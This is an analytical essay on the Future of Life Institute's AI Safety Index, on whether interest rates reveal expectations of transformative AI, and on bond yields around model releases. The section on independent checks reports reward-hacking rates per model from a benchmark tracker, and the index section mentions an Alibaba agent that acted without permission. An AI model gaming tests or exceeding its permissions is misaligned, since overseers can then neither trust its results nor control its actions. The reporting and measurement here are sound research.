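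In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, the news agency ANI reported that month. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

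A company can sincerely pledge to slow down if the others do and still never slow down, because one refusal releases every company from the pledge. A company that doesn't want to slow down can make the same pledge if it expects another to refuse. Commitments to embedded evaluators are easier to grade. Anthropic made one without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, so a grader can ask the evaluators whether they have started work and what they are allowed to see.

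## How the AI Safety Index turns 37 indicators into one grade

The AI Safety Index gives each company one letter grade that covers its promises and policies as well as its test results, incidents, corporate structure and lobbying. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute released the fourth edition in July 2026 and still listed it as the latest in early December.

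### From evidence to letters

The institute selected nine companies, mostly for the strength of their models, and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers
- current harms (9), including benchmark results, privacy, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4), which follow SaferAI's four headings
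- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), mainly legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), such as published specifications, signed codes and positions on regulation

Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

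Seven reviewers, most of them academics in machine learning or AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade for each domain. Written scales define the grades. In governance, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps, and a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting problems. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, but did not grade the indicators individually. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

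An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domains:

S = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6,

where Dₖ is the average grade in domain k. The calculation therefore starts from at most 42 letters per company (seven reviewers times six domains). The 37 indicators affect the score only through the reviewers' judgment.

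| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
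| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

### What rounding does to the grades

Anyone can try to reproduce the totals from the published letters. Anthropic received C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, in the order of the domains above, and OpenAI received C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-:

Anthropic: (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

OpenAI: (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.10

Both results are lower than the published scores of 2.66 and 2.28, apparently because the institute rounds down when it converts an average to a letter. A domain average of 2.69, for example, is still a C+. Under that rule, Anthropic's letters fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, and OpenAI's fit any from 2.10 to just under 2.45, so the published scores are consistent with simple averages.

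The institute reports that three companies failed, but if it rounded to the nearest grade instead of down, only Mistral would fail. xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and Anthropic would rise to B-. The letter grades can also order two companies differently from their totals. Alibaba Cloud's letters are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, yet Z.ai's total is 0.01 higher.

The published text doesn't quite match the scorecard. In one passage, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the scorecard gives it a C, which is also the grade that *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports. The text also says that no company exceeds C- in existential safety, which is true but implies that at least one company got a C-, when the highest grade in the scorecard is D+. Different rounding might explain both mismatches, since an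 average of 1.6 is a D+ when rounded down and a C- when rounded to the nearest grade.

### If only existential safety counted

The index gives all six domains equal weight, but a reader who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI might count only existential safety. In that domain, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies get an F. Anthropic's unrounded average there must be slightly higher than OpenAI's, because the institute says Anthropic leads every domain except risk assessment.

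The top three companies would keep their order under almost any weighting of the six domains, because Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The weights matter more for lower-ranked companies. Meta comes fourth overall, but it would fall behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud if only current harms counted, partly because of its record on children's safety.

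The level of the grades changes more. Each of the top three companies scores worst on existential safety and best on information sharing. Averaging the two domains hides how much better the companies do on what they publish than on their preparations for more powerful systems.

Even the existential safety grade measures a company's strategy, internal monitoring, published safety research and support for outside researchers, not how well its models are aligned. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leaders, and placed them above the rest because of their research and their support for others' work. A company could therefore earn a better grade by publishing more papers, even if they didn't help anyone control a model.

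### Four editions, four panels

The method has changed in every edition, although the institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time.

| Edition | Reviewers | Companies | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| Summer 2025 | 6 | 7 | 33 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
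| Summer 2026 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 |

Both companies' scores rose most between the first two editions, which is also when the list of indicators changed most. Since then Anthropic's score has barely moved. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether its safety practices kept up with its models or stood still while the models became more dangerous.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026 after its score dropped by just 0.03, crossing the boundary at 2.3. If one of six reviewers graded OpenAI a full letter lower than before in one domain, the total would fall by 1/36, or about 0.03. Since the previous edition, two reviewers had left the panel and Robert Trager of Oxford University had joined. The institute had also added two indicators, and OpenAI's models had become more capable, so nobody can tell from the published grades what caused the drop.

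The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C. The largest drop was in risk assessment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a B in that domain, and in 2026 both got a C+, although the domain's six indicators had not changed.

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower the second time, and the average change across all eight was −0.16. The reviewers may have expected more careful testing of more capable models. They complained that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. If they did expect more, the lower grades mean that testing did not keep pace with the models. But a slightly stricter panel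 would produce the same grades.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- after the company dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, even though one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the framework's detail, its provision for outside reviews and its named officer. Most of the reviewers who graded that domain presumably thought the added detail outweighed the lost pledge, which is defensible. But a reader who saw only the grade would think that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

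### Points for signing things

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company joined something:

- It filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima process for AI developers.
- It signed the EU's code of practice.
- It signed the Seoul commitments.
- It answered the institute's own survey.
- It endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

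If every reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally and raised a company's grade from F to A on the survey alone, the company's overall score would rise by 4/60, or about 0.07 points. That is more than twice the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from C+.

Readers can infer little about the rest of a company's conduct from what it has signed. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework and finished last. Meta refused to sign the EU code and finished fourth. Z.ai's chief executive endorsed the statement on superintelligence, which no other company's leadership did, but the reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety.

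A better reason to count the survey is that companies sometimes disclose things in it that they don't publish elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed that one round of external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Both answers are probably true, since neither flatters the company. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the previous edition.

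In that edition, the Future of Life Institute also advised companies on how to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". It told Meta to complete the survey, and told several companies to sign or consider signing the EU code. This is sensible advice for a campaign for more disclosure, but it invites the problem described by Goodhart's law, because a company that follows it gets a better grade without changing its models.

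Meta did answer the next survey, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, and its score fell by 0.52. Survey participation probably explains only a small part of either change. DeepSeek answered neither survey, and its score fell by 0.55.

### What the reviewers could and could not see

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results for a company's models. The reviewers considered passing these benchmarks "basic functionality", and the institute advises treating the results as a floor. The indicator for incidents also covers some model behaviour, such as an Alibaba agent that acted without permission. Most of the other indicators assess the company rather than its models.

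Some of the evidence is only distantly related to AI safety. The sheet on whistleblowing at Google DeepMind includes the case of a sales employee at Google's British business who reported a manager's sexual misconduct and later lost a retaliation claim. The evidence on Alibaba Cloud includes the 2021 dismissal of a woman who had accused her manager of sexual assault. These cases are weak evidence about whether an engineer could report a dangerous model, although a company that punishes people for reporting one kind of wrongdoing may well punish them for reporting another. Large, old companies have also had more staff and more time in which such cases could arise. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no recorded cases, and the reviewers disagreed about whether that should count in their favour.

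The military indicator marks companies down for military work. This can be reasonable in an assessment of responsible conduct, but it makes the overall grade a worse indicator of alignment. A model that does exactly what an army intends is well aligned with its users, however objectionable the operation.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is the index's main limitation. It can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, for instance, because companies rarely publish this. A poor grade can therefore mean poor practice or poor disclosure, as with the scores for the White House commitments. The evidence was also out of date by the time many people read the index. The reviewers graded Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI on GPT-5.5, and both companies had released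 newer models by the end of July. None of the evidence covers that summer's incidents.

### Mistral's objection and the institute's own position

Mistral, a French developer, first appeared in the Index in 2026 and came last. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company objected that the criteria suit closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, and penalise open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral argues that the businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build the safety controls they need.

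The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is hard to do once customers have the weights. But the risk is real, since people who want to misuse a model can remove the safeguards too. Other indicators have nothing to do with openness, and Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

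NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was "very disappointed" that Mistral came last. He said the institute had contacted the company many times without getting answers to its survey. Mistral said it complies with the EU's AI law.

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate. It organised the statement on superintelligence that it counts as an indicator, and it campaigns under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Some of the reviewers campaign as well. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded the organisation Evitable. On its results page, the institute quotes Krueger calling companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

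Low grades help an organisation argue for regulation, so the level of the grades warrants more caution than the ranking, which would stay the same if the reviewers were equally harsh on every company. Some indicators, however, directly reward agreement with the institute. A company gains by supporting safety laws and endorsing a ban on superintelligence, and loses by lobbying against regulation. Someone who thinks those laws are mistaken has little reason to accept that part of the grade, even if they trust the reviewers.

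### How much raters of the same companies disagree

Investors have more experience with similar grades, called ESG ratings, which several agencies sell and which assess how companies behave on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. One likely reason for the difference is that credit agencies can check their ratings against whether borrowers repay, whereas ESG agencies have no comparable outcome to check against. Raters of AI safety don't have one either.

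Berg and his co-authors traced the disagreement to three causes. Two agencies can differ in scope, if only one of them considers lobbying, for example. They can differ in measurement, if one judges working conditions by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. And they can give the same category different weights. For the categories that agencies A and B both cover, the difference between their ratings of a company is

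R_A − R_B = Σ w_B(s_A − s_B) + Σ (w_A − w_B)s_A,

where s is an agency's score for a category and w its weight. The first sum comes from measurement and the second from weights. Differences in scope add the categories that only one agency covers. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

If AI ratings behave similarly, the AI Safety Index's lack of fixed weights matters less than whether two reviewers who read the same evidence would give the same grade. Outsiders can't calculate how often reviewers agree because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published how often their two graders of the White House commitments agreed. The institute could allow a similar check by publishing individual grades without the reviewers' names.

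Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in specific categories. The same could happen in the Index, where one reviewer may grade a company in several domains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in all six domains. They may be better in each, or a good general impression may have raised some of their grades.

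Agreement between the index and other AI ratings is also not independent confirmation, because the graders had much of the same material. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the safety frameworks domain, and it drew on AI Lab Watch's records for safety research. The institute and SaferAI both graded the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they ranked the five in the same order except that Google DeepMind and Meta swapped third and fourth place.

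Testing the models directly would be a more independent check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, which runs 17 benchmarks on models acting as agents. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which fits their positions in the Index. The reward hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

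Google's results are less consistent. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than Grok, but its Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection better than any others in the tracker. Flash belongs to a cheaper line of models, so part of the gap may come from comparing different products. A customer choosing between these models couldn't tell from Google's C grade how they differ.

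## Interest rates and expectations of advanced AI

Long-term interest rates depend partly on how much people want to save, so they might reflect how people expect AI to affect their lives. Unlike safety ratings, they don't depend on what AI companies publish or how graders judge it.

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. They turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and were still revising it in June 2026. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it to make them far richer have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have none. In both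 cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher rates.

Chow and his co-authors count AI as aligned if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and as unaligned if it causes human extinction. These definitions leave out most of what alignment usually covers, such as whether a model deceives its users.

### From saving to a formula

Suppose a household lends one unit of consumption for a year at the real rate r. It gets back 1 + r, provided that humanity still exists. The household's decision depends on four things:

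- ρ, its impatience, or how much less it values consumption just because it comes a year later
- g, the growth rate of its consumption
- γ, its aversion to uneven consumption (at γ = 1, someone twice as rich values an extra unit half as much)
- δ, the yearly chance of extinction

The household is indifferent between spending the unit and lending it if

1 = (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ).

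If the right-hand side were larger, households would save more and the rate would fall until the two sides matched. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ.

The table sets impatience at 1% and γ at 1.

| What people expect | Impatience | Growth × γ | Extinction risk | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
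| Fast growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth, high extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 8% | 11% |

The last two rates are only approximately equal. The exact equation gives 11.1% and 12.0%, but the two would match if the extinction risk were 7.3% instead of 8%. With 30% growth, the approximate formula gives a rate of 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected for their post.

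An investor can't tell from an 11% interest rate whether other people expect a boom or fear extinction. Suppose people have the expectations in the third row of the table, and then researchers solve alignment, which removes the extinction risk. If people then expected growth of 10%, the rate would stay at 11%. If they still expected growth of 2%, it would fall to 3%, and if they expected 15%, it would rise to 16%. So even if bond investors were perfectly informed, alignment progress could raise interest rates, lower them or leave them unchanged.

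### What rates can reveal about timing

The level of rates might still show how soon people expect transformative AI. A bond's price averages over possible futures, and the futures in which its payout is worthless add nothing to the price. Let p be the probability that humanity goes extinct, or becomes so rich that money no longer matters, before a bond matures in T years. If nothing else changes, the price falls by the factor 1 − p and the yearly yield rises by

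−ln(1 − p) / T.

This is a special case of a formula in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026).

| Probability before the bond matures | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors thought transformative AI was as likely as not within ten years, the ten-year real interest rate should be very high. It ended 2022 at 1.6% in the United States, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of up to ten years. The evidence about longer timelines is weaker. The American 30-year real rate also ended 2022 at 1.6%, 0.9 percentage points above its average for the year. A 25% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would raise the rate by only slightly more than that, so ordinary fluctuations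 could hide investors' expectation of such a chance.

Rates have since risen from their lows. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compares four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. All four are based on the prices of inflation-linked US government bonds. The estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and 30 September 2025, but they were still in the low single digits, far below 11%.

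In the formula, one more percentage point of expected growth or a 1% yearly risk of extinction could each raise the interest rate by one point. But most of the rise in rates came between 2021 and 2023, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not attribute any of it to AI news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise. They call the rest a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as trade barriers and geopolitical tension.

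Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing demand for investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, has called AI "structurally disinflationary". Christensen and Rudebusch interpret this as an argument that real rates can stay lower for some time.

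### Do rates follow growth?

In their post, Chow and his co-authors plotted real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against later growth. Higher rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They warned that the data points overlap in time and that the four economies tend to grow together, so there are fewer independent observations than data points.

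The paper adds professional forecasters' predictions of growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries. To estimate real rates in countries without suitable inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues subtracted forecast inflation and an estimate of government default risk from the ordinary bond yield. They found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth, and that the two tended to change in the same direction. They got a similar result when they used surges in patenting to isolate changes in expected growth that interest rates were unlikely to have caused. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds that medium-term real rates correlate with both expected and realised growth.

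Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relationship between real interest rates and growth. Many used short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy, so high rates can precede low growth. Others estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected American inflation for the coming year at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. It would therefore have understated the real rate by one percentage point.

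The evidence supports the growth half of the argument at ordinary growth rates. No country in the data came close to expecting 30% growth, so the evidence can't show whether the relationship would hold if growth jumped to that level.

There is much less evidence on extinction risk. Chow and his co-authors found essentially no research on how it affects real rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results make it plausible that people who expect to die sooner invest less in their future. However, someone with Huntington's can still save for their children, which would be pointless before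 an extinction.

### Who profits from predicting the end?

Markets normally correct a wrong price because investors can profit from the error. An investor who expects extinction could short long-term bonds by borrowing and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. A 30-year bond with a single final payment loses about 26% of its value if its real rate rises by one percentage point. But the investor benefits only if others come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the gains.

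Under the formula, rates also rise if enough people stop saving, even if nobody wins such a bet. But asset prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a few thousand worried AI researchers emptying their savings accounts would hardly move the rate. Most people who take the risk seriously would also keep saving in case they survive. In the example with an 8% yearly risk, a saver still has a 92% chance of using the money next year.

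This objection weakens the extinction part of the argument more than the growth part. Someone who correctly bets on a boom can spend the winnings, although the money will matter less if they are already much richer by then. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't fear extinction.

### Growth that leaves people wanting more

Growth raises rates only if an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI only let people buy ten times as much food and furniture, they would have little reason to save for more. But if it also led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to their lives, they might save as much as they could to afford it.

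Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep the value of extra money high. They describe a similar exception for people who care only about how much they consume compared with others. If everyone's consumption grew equally, these people would feel no richer and would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues expect actual preferences to be only partly like this, in which case rapid growth would still raise interest rates, but by less than the simple formula suggests.

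Expecting extinction would raise interest rates even in these exceptional cases. If everyone fit the exceptions, a jump in rates caused by AI would indicate fear rather than hope, because expecting a good outcome would not raise rates. Nobody knows how close the real economy is to that case.

### Uncertainty and unequal gains

The simple formula also assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution. When growth follows a standard bell-shaped (lognormal) distribution with variance V, the formula without extinction risk becomes

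r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V.

With impatience of 1%, γ = 2 and expected growth of 5%, the interest rate is 11% if growth is certain. If growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls to 9%. At 20 points it falls to 3%, the same rate as in an ordinary economy with γ = 1. Growth has never been that uncertain in a modern rich country, but forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from very little to explosive growth.

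Fear of some AI disasters would lower interest rates. If people expected a misaligned system to destroy half the economy but leave most people alive, they would save more, because survivors would badly need their savings. The argument that fear of bad outcomes raises rates therefore applies to extinction, not to catastrophes in general.

Unequal gains can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI can automate most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism as a shift of wealth towards people who hold risky assets. People whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few such assets and expect their wages to lose value, so they save more.

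In their original post, Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would matter less than critics thought. If only a small elite became extremely rich, they would own most of the wealth, so their wish to spend earlier would largely determine the interest rate. Chow and colleagues also thought growth above 30% would be impossible unless the whole economy benefited. The first argument depends on who buys safe bonds. If the newly rich hold mostly shares and leave government bonds to worried workers, Maresca's result is plausible, and investors could expect a boom even while rates were low.

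### Are the markets well informed?

Chow and his co-authors interpreted low rates as a sign that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. If investors were underestimating it, philanthropists could borrow cheaply to fund AI safety work, and anyone could bet on rates rising. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the American government bond market alone.

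The case for trusting the market is that professional investors could gain a lot by spotting a mistake of that size, and that government bonds are easy to trade. The argument works even if consumers have little foresight, as long as traders have it. But an investor who bets on higher rates may have to wait ten years to be proved right, and will probably lose clients long before then if rates fall.

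Investors can also process information efficiently and still know little about AI. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, although the answers varied with the wording of the questions. A bond market that accurately reflected economists' views would have low rates even if the AI researchers were right. Those rates would show what investors believe but would be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

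The question was still open more than three years after the original post. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, covered, among other subjects, why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### Could several assets separate the two outcomes?

A single interest rate can't show whether investors expect a boom or extinction, but a second price might. One candidate is the price of a hypothetical government bond whose payout in ten years is proportional to the size of the economy. The two cases with a continuously compounded rate of 11% can be used to compare this bond with an ordinary inflation-linked bond that pays $1 in ten years.

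| Expectation | Price of the ordinary bond | Payout of the growth-linked bond | Price of the growth-linked bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 10%, extinction risk 0% | $0.33 | $2.72 | $0.90 |
| Growth 2%, extinction risk 8% | $0.33 | $1.22 if humanity survives | $0.41 |

The ordinary bond costs the same in both cases, but the growth-linked bond costs 2.7 times as much as the ordinary bond in the first case and 1.2 times as much in the second. These ratios show the expected growth. Subtracting growth and impatience from the interest rate leaves an extinction risk of 0% in the first case and 8% in the second.

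The method works in this example because every other quantity is known. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on the futures in which money still has value, so analysts can't use it to measure the chance of extinction directly. They have to calculate that chance from the part of the interest rate that other factors don't explain, and any error in estimating those factors distorts the result.

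These errors could be large. According to Chow and his co-authors, economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5. Suppose the growth expectation inferred from the bonds is 5% and the real rate is 11%. The implied extinction risk is then 5% a year if γ is 1, but zero if γ is 2.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests looking at existing assets instead. It predicts high interest rates in both cases, but different prices for things that produce income and things that people enjoy:

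- If AI greatly increases production, AI assets and whatever complements them become expensive, while companies that AI can replace lose value.
- If investors expect AI to kill everyone, productive assets become cheap, while goods that people can enjoy before the end become expensive.

High interest rates combined with cheap chip factories and expensive holiday villas would suggest fear of advanced AI more than hope for it. But people who expect to be rich soon would also want to enjoy more today, so expensive villas alone would be weak evidence of fear. Share prices are hard to interpret because a company's profits can change without the economy's growth changing, and because higher interest rates reduce the present value of those profits.

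In Andrews and Farboodi's model, extinction and an economy so abundant that nobody needs money have the same effect on asset prices, because a financial payout is worthless in both. Prices can therefore help to distinguish extinction from ordinary prosperity, but not from that kind of abundance.

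## Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, including deficits and trade. An event study tries to isolate the effect of a piece of news by comparing prices around its date with prices at other times. Unrelated news should push bond yields up about as often as down, so if yields usually move the same way around AI announcements, AI is a more likely cause.

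Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers users prefer. At some maturities, yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average. They were still lower about six weeks after the release.

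A bond's price rises when its yield falls. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version of the study, gets this backwards and reports that bond prices fell.

### Separating releases from other news

Some outsiders learn about models before their release. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days early. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used windows that began 15 or 30 trading days before each release and ended the same number of days after it. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early fall, but so could something unrelated to the model.

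The windows also overlap, since 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025 and five of those fall between 30 January and 27 February. To separate the releases, the researchers estimated

Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t,

where Δy_t is the change in a yield on day t, τ is a release date and α_j is the typical change j trading days after a release, or before it if j is negative. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t is j days from release τ, and 0 otherwise. A day that comes three days after one release and ten days before another counts towards both α₃ and α₋₁₀. Adding up the α's gives the total change over the window. The method works best if every release has the same effect and overlapping effects simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

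Yields move every day, so the researchers also had to check whether the falls were larger than chance would produce. They used two main tests:

- In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases, and counted how often these produced changes as extreme as the real ones. This assumes that release dates are random within a year, which is doubtful if companies hurry to answer each other's releases.
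- In the time-shift test, they kept the spacing of the release dates and slid the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for clusters of releases, but it needs 199 days of later data, so they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

### Faster and slower progress

A release can also be bad news about the pace of AI, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases using Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts. They used its forecasts of when the first general AI system, defined by a set of tests that include robotics, will arrive. They labelled a release "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after it, and "slower" otherwise. This gave 17 faster and 13 slower dates.

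Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held. The researchers adjusted the p-values for having tested many maturities.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
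| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the faster releases. The evidence is fairly strong in the shorter window and much weaker in the longer one, which includes more unrelated news.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. A better check is to correlate the forecast changes with the yield changes. In the 15-day window, bigger forecast changes tended to come with bigger yield changes, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked ones. In the 30-day window, the correlations were small and insignificant. The forecast changes cover about six weeks, so the forecasts might also have moved for reasons other than the release.

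No single release seems to explain the result, since dropping any one date changed little. That includes the date when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, even though a banking panic can lower yields by itself. Dropping two or three dates did not change the direction of the result, although some combinations made it insignificant. The falls around faster releases remained significant at longer maturities after the researchers controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The same was true when they drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic reports or bond auctions.

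### Less growth or fewer extremes

To convert the fall into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used a model much like the interest-rate formula of Chow and colleagues. They looked at inflation-linked bonds and calculated the average yearly rate that investors could lock in today for a period starting ten years from now and lasting n years. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, this rate is roughly

f(n) = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²nσ²,

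where ρ (impatience), γ (aversion to uneven consumption) and g (expected growth) are as before, and δ is now the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or boundless abundance. The last term is uncertainty about long-run growth. It increases with n because an error in a permanent growth rate compounds.

If releases had made investors less certain about growth, f(n) would have fallen more for larger n. Instead it fell by about the same amount for every n, which leaves

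γΔg + Δδ = −0.098 percentage points per release.

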